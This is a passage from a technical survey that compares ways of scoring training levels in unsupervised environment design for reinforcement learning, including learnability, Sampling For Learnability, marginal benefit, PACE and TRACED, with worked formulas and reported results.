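Mead and colleagues compared the scores in two types of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. In the plain type, the student only has to reach a goal. The second type adds a key and a locked door, with no separate reward for using either. In most random levels of this type, the student can ignore the key because the door does not block its way. They tested the students on eight hand-designed mazes of each type. In those of the second type, the student had to unlock the door to reach the goal. The table gives average success rates over eight training runs.

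| Teacher | Score | Plain mazes | Key-and-door mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | – | 76% | 52% |
| PLR | PVL | 75% | 3% |
| PLR | MaxMC | 83% | 29% |
| PLR | MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL | PVL | 87% | 45% |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86% | 72% |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91% | 90% |

In the plain mazes MNA had a modest advantage, with standard errors of about one to three percentage points for the replay methods. Its advantage was much larger in the key-and-door mazes. There, PLR with PVL never solved six of the eight test mazes and did far worse than domain randomisation, so choosing levels by PVL hurt training. One would expect this if PVL kept selecting levels the student could already solve without the key. Replacing PVL with MNA, with nothing else changed, raised PLR's success rate from 3% to 84%. MNA did best, at 96% and 93%, when Mead and colleagues used it to train a generator that builds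 each level while the student explores it.

These results are strong evidence that MNA is a better score for this kind of maze, where a small share of levels requires a skill that the rest do not. They do not show that MNA measures regret accurately, because Mead and colleagues evaluated it by how well students trained with it performed and did not compare it with known regrets.

MNA also did not outperform MaxMC everywhere. In a version of Sokoban with 9 × 9 training levels and 20 hand-designed test puzzles, PLR reached 36% with either score, while ACCEL reached 51% with MaxMC but only 21% with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since one unreachable box is enough to make a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are probably hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better when hard levels already make up a large share of those with a non-zero score. In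 that case, a teacher gains less from a score that favors difficult levels.

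## Learnability, or how often a level is solved

PVL, MaxMC and MNA all go wrong when the student's value function is inaccurate. A teacher can avoid the value function altogether by having the student attempt each level several times and counting the successes. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the level's learnability is:

learnability = p(1 − p)

The score is 0 on levels the student always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. In the simplified five-level calculation, PVL also equals p(1 − p) when the value function's predictions are accurate, so learnability is roughly PVL without prediction errors.

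Rutherford and colleagues took the formula from *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). The formula expresses the zone of proximal development, an idea from educational psychology that learners progress fastest on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Some earlier methods drew tasks with a success rate between two thresholds, which the designer had to tune.

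### Three arguments for the formula

The informal argument treats p as the chance that the student succeeds on an attempt and so can learn from it, and 1 − p as the most the student's success rate can still rise. Their product is then the expected improvement. This assumes that the student learns nothing from failures, that a perfect student would always succeed, and that one success produces the same fraction of the possible improvement on every level.

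Tzannetos and colleagues derive the formula for REINFORCE, an early learning algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. Each of their tasks is a single choice between two actions. The good action reaches the goal with probability p*, which is therefore the best achievable success rate, and the other action never does. A student that picks the good action with probability q has a success rate of p = p*q. Its parameters change only after a success, when the two parameters for that task each move by η(1 − q) in the right direction, where η is the learning rate. The expected progress from one attempt is:

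p × 2η(1 − q) = 2ηp(1 − p/p*)

If p* is 1 for every task, this is proportional to p(1 − p), and the task with the highest learnability gives the largest expected step.

They also analyse a more abstract student, whose success rate moves a fraction α of the way towards p* after a success and a smaller fraction β after a failure. With α = 1 and β = 0, the expected progress is p(p* − p), which is the score they originally propose. The result changes if the student also learns from failures. With p* = 1, the most useful level is one the student solves a third of the time if β is a quarter of α, and one it never solves if β is half of α.

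Both derivations assume that training on one task doesn't change the student's performance on any other. UED relies on the opposite, because it aims to improve performance on levels the student hasn't trained on. The derivations therefore support learnability for a fixed set of unrelated tasks, but are only suggestive for a large space of related mazes.

The remaining argument is that p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the student's results are. This holds whatever p* is and however the student learns, but it does not by itself explain why inconsistency should be useful. In a deterministic level, the inconsistency comes from the student's random choice of actions. Some of its action sequences succeed, and training can make those more likely. In a level with random events, the inconsistency may come entirely from those events.

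Tzannetos and colleagues also tested whether both factors matter. In one task, the student steered a point through a gate to a goal, and in the other it chose commands to turn one small grid into another. The table gives average success rates on the training tasks after a million training steps.

| Basis for choosing tasks | Point and gate | Grid commands |
|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p), with p measured | 0.84 | 0.76 |
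| p(1 − p), with p predicted by the value function | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| p alone | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1 − p alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PLR | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Uniform random choice | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Neither factor worked well alone, and choosing the tasks with the most room to improve taught the student almost nothing. But measuring p took many environment steps. Including the attempts used for scoring, the version in the first row needed about 17 million steps in the first task and 34 million in the second, while PLR and uniform choice needed 1 million. With a total budget of about 2 million steps, that version's success rates fell to 0.60 and 0.73.

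### How Sampling For Learnability works

Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), applies the score to a practically unlimited supply of random levels. With its default settings, it repeats these steps:

1. The program generates 5,000 random levels and runs the current policy on each for 2,000 time steps, which usually covers several attempts. The student does not train on these attempts.
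2. It computes p(1 − p) for each level and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest scores.
3. For each of the next 50 policy updates, it assembles 256 levels. It draws half of them uniformly from the stored levels and generates the other half at random. The student trains on all of them.
4. It discards the stored levels and starts again.

SFL needs no staleness term because no score is more than 50 updates old. It also does not rank levels within the buffer, so the score only determines which levels enter it.

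Rutherford and colleagues report that these defaults work well across domains, but they used different settings in their main experiments. In JaxNav, the robot navigation task, they kept 100 levels and trained only on those. In Minigrid, a set of gridworld mazes, they scored 25,000 levels at a time and rebuilt the buffer every 100 updates. In XLand-Minigrid, they scored 40,000 levels and kept 8,192.

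The small buffer suits JaxNav because partly solved levels are rare there. The random levels SFL scored averaged about 0.01 in learnability. Even if the best 1,000 of 5,000 levels held all the learnability, they would average only about 0.05. The levels SFL selected averaged 0.22, with a success rate of 59%. Rutherford and colleagues also suggest that the small buffer helps because JaxNav is hard enough for students to benefit from repeated practice on the same levels.

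### Matching the compute

Scoring can take more simulator steps than training. In JaxNav, each rebuild uses 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. In Minigrid, the figures are 50 million and 6.6 million. Scoring is still fast because the program runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor and computes no gradients for them. In one timed Minigrid iteration, scoring took 2.2 seconds and training took 35 seconds.

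Rutherford and colleagues therefore shortened SFL's training by about 6% in single-robot JaxNav, so that it took as long as ACCEL's, and matched its running time to PLR's in XLand-Minigrid. In Minigrid, they gave every method the same number of policy updates because SFL's extra time was negligible. They also matched updates in four-robot JaxNav, even though one SFL run took about 25 hours there and one ACCEL run about 18.

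These comparisons are fair for anyone with a fast parallel simulator. SFL would do much worse in them if each simulator step were slow, because it uses more than half of its steps in JaxNav just to choose levels.

### Results in three domains

Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods by CVaR, the mean success rate on each method's own worst few per cent of levels. In single-robot JaxNav, SFL scored higher than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation. With four robots, where the learnability score is the sum of p(1 − p) over the robots, the established UED methods did not beat domain randomisation. SFL beat them all over five training runs, both on random maps and on hand-designed maps with up to ten robots. However, it had more computing time than ACCEL.

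The results were closer in Minigrid, where most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes and SFL was ahead only on CVaR. SFL lost that advantage when Rutherford and colleagues limited the test mazes to 30 walls instead of 60. In XLand-Minigrid, SFL outperformed PLR and domain randomisation over five runs. ACCEL could not be used there because it works by editing levels, and the tasks came from a fixed database.

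More tuning of SFL does not explain these results. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues used 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL, and they had tuned the underlying PPO settings for domain randomisation.

The exact shape of the score seems to matter less than leaving out levels the student always or never solves. Rutherford and colleagues tried giving all the remaining levels the same score. This did worse than p(1 − p) but beat all the UED baselines in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, so much of SFL's gain comes from leaving out those levels. Moving the peak of the score from p = 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly in JaxNav, but performance was poor with the peak at 0.99.

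Other researchers have since adopted the score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it to select levels, citing the weak relationship between learnability and the older regret estimates.

### Estimating p from a few attempts

The teacher never knows p exactly. After k successes in n attempts, its estimate is p̂ = k/n, and it computes p̂(1 − p̂). The average of p̂ is p, but the average of p̂² is p² + p(1 − p)/n, because the estimate varies. The expected score is therefore:

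E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = (1 − 1/n) p(1 − p)

With ten attempts, the score is 10% too low on average. If every level gets the same number of attempts, this does not affect the ranking of average scores. In SFL, the number of attempts depends on how many episodes fit into 2,000 steps. The score is 25% too low on average for a level with four long episodes, and 2.5% too low for one with forty short episodes. Multiplying the score by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts, would remove the bias except when n = 1. A single attempt always gives a score of 0 because the measured success rate p̂ is either 0 or 1.

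Chance variation in individual scores is a bigger problem. The score is 0 whenever all attempts succeed or all fail. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which presents a method for choosing reasoning questions for language models, gives the probability of this for G attempts as p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table applies both formulas to the five example levels with ten attempts each.

| Level | True regret | True learnability | Average estimate | Chance of a zero score |
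|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.2% |
| Key | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 82% |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.2% |

The key level looks impossible 82% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the student succeeds exactly once and the score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, more than four times the true value. That score may get the level into the buffer if few other levels are partly solved. The teacher would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of recording at least one success.

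More attempts would make the estimate accurate, but the key level would still rank low because its true learnability is only 0.02. Yet its regret is the highest of the five levels. SFL includes it mostly through the random half of each batch, which the JaxNav configuration does not have.

Predicting p from the level itself avoids the extra attempts but introduces a different error. *Goldilocks RL* points out that the true success rate may not be near one half even when the predicted rate is. If the value function can't distinguish a mastered level from an impossible one, it may predict 0.5 for both. Both then get the maximum score of 0.25, although the student would learn nothing from either.

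### Levels that stay half-solved

The coin-flip level has the maximum learnability and, as with PVL, its score never falls. Coin-flip levels therefore rise to the top of the ranking as the student masters the others. If 2% of random levels are coin-flips, a sample of 5,000 contains about 100, enough to fill SFL's 100-level buffer in JaxNav. Once the student has mastered most other solvable levels, coin-flips could take up nearly the whole buffer, and the student would train on almost nothing else.

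The original score, p(p* − p), does not have this problem. The best achievable success rate on the coin-flip level is 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. But p* is usually unknown, and Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, which reduces the score to p(1 − p). They warn that this can go wrong when the best achievable rates are below one half. For instance, if p* is 0.4 on two levels and the student's success rates are 0.4 and 0.2, the scores are 0.24 and 0.16. The first level scores higher even though the student cannot improve on it.

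Rutherford and colleagues restrict SFL to deterministic environments with yes-or-no outcomes, which rules out the coin-flip. Hidden information can still cause the same problem. In the two T-shaped corridors with an unseen goal, only the student's choice is random. A student that turns each way half the time has a learnability of 0.25 in both corridors, and it can't improve in one without getting worse in the other. Training on learnability can therefore stagnate on the same levels as training on exact regret.

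### Beyond yes-or-no outcomes

Many tasks award points instead of success or failure. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, by Monette, Letcher and colleagues, extends learnability to them by starting from its interpretation as a variance. The obvious extension is to score a level by how much the student's returns vary. In several domains, however, returns varied widely on levels where the student did very badly. The extended score therefore multiplies two factors:

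score = σ_level × N(μ_level; μ, σ²)

Here μ_level and σ_level are the mean and standard deviation of the student's returns on the level. N is the normal density with mean μ and variance σ², both calculated from the mean returns of the levels in the buffer. A level scores highly if its returns vary and its mean return is typical of the buffer.

Suppose mean returns in the buffer average 10, with a standard deviation of 4. One level has a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and another has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. The second level's returns vary more, but its mean is two standard deviations below the buffer's average, which multiplies its score by e⁻² ≈ 0.14 relative to a level at that average. The two scores are therefore in the ratio 3 to 0.54.

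With yes-or-no outcomes, this score does not reduce exactly to p(1 − p). If the average success rate in the buffer is 80%, it can rank a level solved 80% of the time above one solved half the time. The score is still meant for deterministic environments, because random rewards would raise σ_level just as they raise p(1 − p).

Monette and colleagues combine the score with a new teacher, NCC, which stores a probability for each level in the buffer. After each round, it shifts probability towards levels with higher scores. A further term rewards the teacher for spreading its choices, so that it does not put everything on one level. They prove that, given enough steps, a basic version of this procedure finds a policy that is approximately stationary. This means that no small change to the policy would noticeably reduce the highest value the teacher's objective can reach against it. The proof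 needs several conditions:

- The set of levels is finite and fixed, episodes have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
- The policy changes smoothly with its parameters and gives every action some minimum probability. The teacher does the same for every level.
- The student learns much more slowly than the teacher, using plain gradient steps and large enough batches.
- The score is regret or the student's negative return, so that the teacher gains exactly when the student loses.

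The last condition excludes learnability. The guarantee also applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the final one. A stationary policy also may not have the smallest possible maximum regret. The theorem is still an advance on the equilibrium argument for PAIRED, which assumes that training converges. Monette and colleagues' experiments used PPO, an adaptive optimiser and usually a buffer that changed during training, none of which the theorem covers.

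No single score was best in every environment, with results averaged over ten runs. In Minigrid, where the teacher could compute regret exactly, NCC with regret was clearly the best method on worst-case levels. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC solved considerably more tasks than earlier methods, but only when it used learnability. In Craftax, a survival game with many kinds of reward, NCC and SFL both outperformed PLR with MaxMC when they used the extended score. NCC and SFL performed similarly, which suggests that the score mattered more there than how the teacher used it. The runs were not matched for time. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC with learnability took about three and a half hours, SFL more than nine, and PLR just under three.

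### Learnability in traffic scenarios

The largest comparison of scores comes from *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (August 2026). Koprulu, Paz and colleagues trained driving policies on recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A single policy controlled up to 64 vehicles in each nine-second scene. A vehicle earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road, neither of which ended the episode.

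They used PLR throughout and changed only the score, so the study tests learnability without the rest of SFL. They compared seven scores with 1,000 training scenes. Five were absolute value loss, PVL, MaxMC, learnability, and a stricter version of learnability that counted a vehicle as successful only if it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The other two measured how far the vehicles' positions or actions differed from the recorded ones. They also trained on 10,000 and 80,000 scenes, with 2 billion steps per run.

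With 1,000 scenes, PLR reached a 99% success rate on test scenes a billion steps earlier than domain randomisation, a 77% reduction in training time. The stricter learnability score was the slowest of the PLR versions. With 10,000 scenes, MaxMC and the difference in actions did best, reducing the steps needed by more than 55%. With 80,000 scenes, learnability did best, matched only by a simple rule that favoured dense traffic. Koprulu and colleagues report that learnability improved sample efficiency by 72% in this setting. The 80,000-scene comparison used two training runs per method, so it is weak evidence that learnability becomes more useful as the number of scenes grows.

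The test was also easier than the training task. The public test data include only about one second of recorded driving, and each vehicle's goal is its last recorded position, so a 99% success rate means that vehicles nearly always reached points about a second's drive away.

In this study's learnability score, p was the share of vehicles that reached their goals in one episode, not the share of repeated attempts that succeeded. A scene with only one controlled vehicle therefore always scores 0. If one of two vehicles always arrives and the other never does, the scene scores 0.25 every time, even though neither vehicle's result varies. The multi-robot version of SFL would give that scene 0 because it computes p(1 − p) separately for each robot.

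This definition also affected which scenes the teacher replayed. One failure among two vehicles gives a score of 0.25, while one failure among twenty gives about 0.05. As failures became rarer during training, the highest-ranked scenes under both learnability scores increasingly had few vehicles. Under regret-based scores, the highest-ranked scenes increasingly had dense traffic.

Students learned faster with learnability, but their final policies scored 0.628 on a standard measure of similarity to human driving, the lowest of the eight methods tested. Policies trained with domain randomisation scored 0.689. Koprulu and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward, which includes nothing for realism. The student learns to maximise that same reward whichever scenes the teacher chooses.

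### When the student can no longer learn

Even an accurate estimate of p describes only the student's current results. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, by Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, calls learnability a proxy for the limit of the student's ability rather than a direct measure of future improvement. They trained students in Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks. As training went on, the networks' parameters grew and their value functions became worse at ranking outcomes, especially in the most complex tasks.

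Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed the student but not how the teacher chose levels. They capped the size of the network's parameters and had the value function predict a distribution over ranges of returns instead of a single number. These changes raised success rates on held-out tasks, combined across PLR, SFL and ACCEL, with the same number of environment steps. SFL's students could therefore have learned more from the levels it selected.

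## Scoring levels by how much the agent learns from them

Regret and learnability describe how much a student could improve on a level, but how much it does improve also depends on its network and learning algorithm. In *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Li, Li and Varakantham (2025) therefore treat regret as an upper limit on what a student can gain from a level. They trained students for 10,000 steps on different levels of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and compared each level's regret with the change in performance. Students tended to gain more on levels with higher regret, but their gains differed greatly between levels with similar regret.

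### Learning progress and marginal benefit

Learning progress is how much the student improves as a result of training on a level. A teacher can estimate it from the change in return between visits:

learning progress ≈ return on this visit − return on the previous visit

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) takes the term "learning progress" from a 2007 paper by Oudeyer and colleagues on intrinsic motivation. The change in a student's performance on a level between visits is a rough estimate of learning progress, because the student trains on many other levels in between and the change includes whatever it learned or forgot there. In the original PLR experiments, scoring levels by the recent slope of the student's returns, which is a score of this type, barely beat uniform sampling.

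Li and colleagues narrow the comparison to a single update. Their score, marginal benefit, is the student's return on a level just after training there minus its return just before:

marginal benefit = U_θ(π_after) − U_θ(π_before)

They use it to train a generator network:

1. The generator builds a level, and the student plays it with its current policy.
2. The program keeps a copy of that policy, and the student trains on the episodes.
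3. The updated student plays the level again. The generator's reward is the difference between the two average returns.
4. The program replaces the old copy with the updated policy, and the next round begins.

The method needs no antagonist, and the generator gets no reward for an impossible level because both returns are the same. But the generator on its own produced many similar levels. The full method, MBeDED, therefore stores a new level only if the states the student visits there differ enough from those it visits on levels already in the buffer.

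An earlier draft, *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (2023), called the same difference an approximation of regret. Its pseudocode measured the difference before the student had trained on the new level, whereas the published version measures it afterwards. In the draft, the two policies differed only by an update on the previous level, so the score reflected how well training on one level carried over to the next.

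Li and colleagues tested MBeDED on a two-legged walker, mazes and car racing, with five training runs each. It beat PAIRED, REPAIRED, a worst-case teacher and domain randomisation on most of the walker's test terrains and on Formula 1 tracks. In the mazes, its average return was similar to or higher than that of domain randomisation. They left out PLR and ACCEL, partly because their results vary so much between runs. They report that marginal benefit predicted how well students generalised in Lunar Lander more accurately than regret or PVL did, but the main experiments don't compare it with the most widely used scores.

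### The cost of comparing two returns

One update usually changes a student very little, and a handful of episodes can't reliably detect a small change. Suppose an update on the half-solved level raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.52, and the student makes ten attempts before the update and ten after. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) ≈ 0.22, which is eleven times the improvement. The measured marginal benefit would be negative about 38% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.02, the size of the improvement, would take about 1,250 attempts before the update and another 1,250 after.

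The noise also differs between levels. With n attempts on each side, the variance of the difference is about 2p(1 − p)/n, which is proportional to learnability. The mastered and impossible levels always score 0, while the half-solved and coin-flip levels often score well above or below 0 by chance. If a teacher keeps only the highest scores from thousands of candidates, it will mostly keep levels with mixed results, much as Sampling For Learnability does. Marginal benefit would at least give the coin-flip level its correct value of 0 when averaged over enough attempts. These calculations are illustrations, not published results.

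### PACE: from parameter change to a score

Yuan and colleagues raise the same objection to marginal benefit, that the variances of the two returns add up and the extra episodes take simulator time. Their method, Parameter Change Environment Design (PACE), measures how much an update changes the parameters of the student's network, rather than how much it changes the return.

Write w for those parameters and J(w) for the student's average return on one level. The derivation has four steps:

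1. The improvement from an update is ΔJ = J(w_new) − J(w_old).
2. For a small update, a straight-line approximation is reasonable. If g is the gradient, which lists how fast J rises with each parameter, then ΔJ ≈ g · (w_new − w_old).
3. Assume that the update is a single step of size α along the gradient, so w_new = w_old + αg. Rearranging gives g = (w_new − w_old)/α.
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives the score:

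PACE score = (1/α) ‖w_new − w_old‖²

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared changes in all the parameters. For example, if a network has two parameters, a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) and a step size of 0.1, the parameters change by 0.03 and 0.04. The squared changes add up to 0.0025, and dividing by the step size gives a score of 0.025. Yuan and colleagues say that the derivation motivates the score and does not describe practical training exactly.

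The program scores a random candidate level by having the student play it, making a provisional update, and measuring how much the parameters change. It then discards the update. The level enters the buffer if its score is higher than the lowest score there, and the teacher chooses which stored levels to replay based on their rank and staleness, as in PLR.

Yuan and colleagues compare the computation needed to measure the parameter change with the 1,000 to 10,000 additional steps of play that marginal benefit typically needs. They leave out the provisional update itself, which Robust PLR does not compute for levels it is only scoring.

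The idea has precedents. Graves and colleagues used the same straight-line approximation to score tasks by the squared size of the gradient. *Automatic Curriculum Learning with Gradient Reward Signals* (Campbell and Yoon, 2023) rewarded a teacher for choosing starting positions that produced large gradients. The teacher helped students learn faster in a simple maze and a simulated-hand task, but made no clear difference in a maze with a four-legged robot.

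### Results for PACE

Yuan and colleagues compared PACE with domain randomisation, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL, using ten training runs per method. In Minigrid, the students trained on 15 × 15 mazes for about 246 million steps and tried 12 standard test mazes afterwards. In the survival game Craftax, they trained for about a billion steps and played 20 test levels. The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for Craftax.

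| | PACE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | 96.4% (80.0–99.7) | PLR: 80.8% (60.7–95.0) |
| Craftax, main text | 0.694 (0.532–0.850) | Robust PLR: 0.618 (0.361–0.832) |
| Craftax, appendix | 0.750 (0.706–0.788) | Domain randomisation: 0.603 (0.530–0.675) |

PACE came first in every comparison, but the intervals overlap in Minigrid and in the main text's Craftax results. The appendix figures show a clearer lead and are consistent with the paper's level-by-level rewards, in which PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL all did worse than domain randomisation.

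Yuan and colleagues also used the test levels to choose the training settings, so the levels were not fully held out. The 51 × 51 mazes were a cleaner test because they were not among those levels. PACE's students solved 72.3% of these mazes, far more than any baseline. They solved only 36% of smaller mazes of the same kind, probably because those episodes ended after 250 steps instead of 3,000.

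The experiments did not compare PACE with Sampling For Learnability, PAIRED or marginal benefit, so the case for PACE over marginal benefit rests only on the argument about compute and noise.

### When the gradient is mostly noise

PACE's derivation uses the true gradient g, but the student has only an estimate ĝ from a few episodes. If the estimate equals the true gradient plus noise that averages to 0, its expected squared size is:

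E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² + variance of ĝ

The expected score is therefore the real improvement, α‖g‖², plus α times the variance. Graves and colleagues derived this result for networks that learn to predict sequences. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that updates depend on random episodes, but they don't acknowledge that this randomness raises the average score.

A very simple student can illustrate the effect on the five example levels, though this calculation is not a published result. On each attempt, the student chooses between two actions, taking one of them with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is its only parameter. On the mastered, half-solved and key levels, one action always succeeds and the other always fails. On the impossible and coin-flip levels, the choice makes no difference, and the student takes each action half the time. The gradient estimate is the return minus the predicted return,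 multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action. The step size is 1.

| Level | True regret | Real improvement | PACE, one attempt | PACE, average of ten attempts | PACE, one attempt, prediction stuck at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Key | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.0184 | 0.0022 | 0.0049 |
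| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0063 | 0.0625 |

With one attempt, the coin-flip level scores the same as the half-solved level, although the student can learn nothing from the coin flip. A win makes the student favour the door it chose, and a loss makes it favour the other. These changes cancel out over time, but the score squares them, so each one counts as progress. Averaging the gradient over ten attempts cuts the coin-flip score to a tenth.

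Nearly all of the score on the key level is noise. About 98% of attempts give a score close to 0, while a lucky success gives 0.92, the highest single score on any of the five levels. A score that high can help a rare level get into the buffer, but it greatly exaggerates what the student learns from an average attempt.

PACE has an advantage over PVL on the mastered level. When the value function wrongly predicts 0.5 there, PVL rises to 0.5, but PACE stays at 0 because a student already certain of its action has nothing to adjust. The same wrong prediction gives the impossible level a PACE score of 0.0625, so PACE still depends on the value function through PPO's updates.

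Graves and colleagues removed the bias in their own setting by training on one sample from a task and measuring the improvement on a second. A similar fix for PACE would be to estimate the gradient from two separate batches of episodes on the same level and take the dot product of the two estimates. Independent noise would then average out, so the coin-flip level would have an expected score of 0. The score would still vary between measurements, and each level would need a second batch.

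The bias seemed to matter in their experiments. One set of 169 tasks required a network to repeat a string of bits a given number of times. Choosing tasks by squared gradient size worked much worse than choosing them uniformly, while choosing them by directly measured change in prediction error worked somewhat better. These networks were not reinforcement learning agents, so the result suggests that PACE could have the same problem but does not test it directly.

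Changing the learner can also limit the problem. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 rewards for a program that chose which of several changing quantities to observe and predict. Simple rewards, such as the change in a predictor's weights, worked well if each predictor slowed its own learning when it could make no progress. A PPO student with one step size for all levels does not do this, so it keeps adjusting its parameters in response to coin flips.

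### Optimisers and clipping

PACE's derivation also assumes that the parameters move in proportion to the gradient. But many students use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If the program reset Adam's averages before each provisional update, the first step would move almost every parameter by about α, whatever the size of its gradient, so nearly every level would get the same score. If the program kept the averages from earlier training, the step would include momentum from previous levels, and even a mastered level with no gradient could get a positive score.

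Yuan and colleagues do not name their optimiser, so it is unclear how far this affects their results. They cap the overall size of the gradient at 0.5 in Minigrid and 1.0 in Craftax. With plain gradient steps, all levels whose gradients exceed the cap would move the parameters equally far. This analysis also goes beyond the published work. The experiments show that PACE selected useful levels, but they do not compare its scores with measured improvements.

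Even a perfect measure of improvement on one level can be misleading, because a student that gets better at one of the T-shaped corridors gets worse at the other. A teacher also needs to measure how training on one level affects performance on the others.

### TRACED and co-learnability

In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) try to measure this effect across levels. Their method, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, keeps ACCEL's procedure for editing and replaying levels but changes the score in two ways.

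The first change adds a transition-prediction error to PVL. A separate network learns to predict what the student will observe next, given its current observation and action. The average error over an episode, multiplied by a weight a, becomes part of the regret estimate:

estimated regret = PVL + a × average transition-prediction error

Cho and colleagues argue that PVL captures errors in the student's value function but not in a model of how the environment works. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, such model errors change predicted value by at most a constant times the transition-prediction error. They conclude that adding the prediction error to PVL gives a tighter worst-case bound on regret, but this does not follow. An effect of at most 1 may be 0, in which case adding 1 would make the estimate worse. The student also does not use the prediction network to choose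 its actions, so the network's mistakes need not lower the student's return.

The added term may be more useful as a measure of how unfamiliar a level is. But on the coin-flip level, no network can predict which door leads to the goal, so some of the error never goes away. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the signal becomes noisy in highly random environments.

The second change is co-learnability, an estimate of whether training on one level helps on others. Let Dⱼ(k) be the latest regret estimate for level j at training step k. For a level i that the student trains on at step k:

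co-learnability of i = average of [Dⱼ(k) − Dⱼ(k+1)] over all levels j replayed at step k+1

Suppose the student trains on levels A, B, C and D, then replays E and F at the next step. E's estimated regret falls from 0.40 to 0.30, and F's rises from 0.20 to 0.22. The average fall is (0.10 − 0.02)/2 = 0.04, so A, B, C and D each get a co-learnability of 0.04.

The formula cannot separate the effects of levels in the same batch. If the student learned a useful skill from A and nothing from B, both levels get the same credit. The previous estimates for E and F may also be many steps old, in which case the change includes everything the student has learned since then. Cho and colleagues note that Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, could in principle isolate each level's contribution, but would take too much computation.

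The teacher adds co-learnability, multiplied by a weight b, to the estimated regret and ranks levels for replay by the total.

### What TRACED's experiments found

On 12 test mazes in Minigrid, TRACED's students had an average success rate of 66% after 10,000 policy updates, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust PLR. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and robust PLR 65%. TRACED matched the best baseline with half the updates, and its 10,000 updates took about 6% longer than ACCEL's. Cho and colleagues did not report TRACED at 20,000 updates because success rates for both TRACED and ACCEL rose and fell in longer trial runs, so the results show that TRACED's students learn faster but not that they reach a higher final success rate.

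With the two-legged walker, TRACED's return after 10,000 updates averaged 90 over five training runs, compared with 50 for ACCEL. TRACED also introduced difficult terrain sooner. After 10,000 updates, about 15% of the levels in its buffer exceeded at least two of four difficulty thresholds, while ACCEL's buffer had no such levels after 20,000.

Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Cho and colleagues compared their method, TRACED, with Sampling For Learnability. In the multi-robot version of JaxNav, TRACED performed about as well as Sampling For Learnability and better than robust PLR. This test used three training runs and stopped after 4,550 updates, about a fifth of the original training length.

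Cho and colleagues also tested the score without each of its components in turn. In Minigrid, they did this twice, once by removing the component and once by setting its weight to 0. The two methods should be equivalent, but their results differ.

| Version | Minigrid, component removed | Minigrid, weight set to 0 | Walker, average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACED | 70% | 70% | 90 |
| No co-learnability | 65% | 50% | 78 |
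| No transition-prediction error | 40% | 60% | 62 |
| ACCEL | 49% | – | 50 |

The full method did best in each case, which suggests that both parts help, but it is less clear which one matters more. Removing the transition-prediction error hurt performance more than removing co-learnability in the first Minigrid test and with the walker, but less in the second Minigrid test. In the first test, students trained with co-learnability but without the transition-prediction error did worse than those trained with plain ACCEL.

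The balance between the two weights also seems to matter. In Minigrid, changing either weight by a quarter lowered the average success rate from 70% to between 45% and 63%, although each of these settings had only one training run.

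## Where candidate levels come from

A score can only rank the levels the teacher gives it. If none of the candidates requires a key, the student will not practise using one, however good the score is. Most teachers get their candidates by drawing random levels, editing stored levels, or training a neural network to build them.

### Random sampling

Suppose one in 10,000 random levels requires a key. The chance of finding at least one such level in n draws is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, so the teacher needs about 6,900 draws for an even chance and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Sampling For Learnability scores 5,000 random levels at a time by default, so about 39% of its batches would contain at least one.

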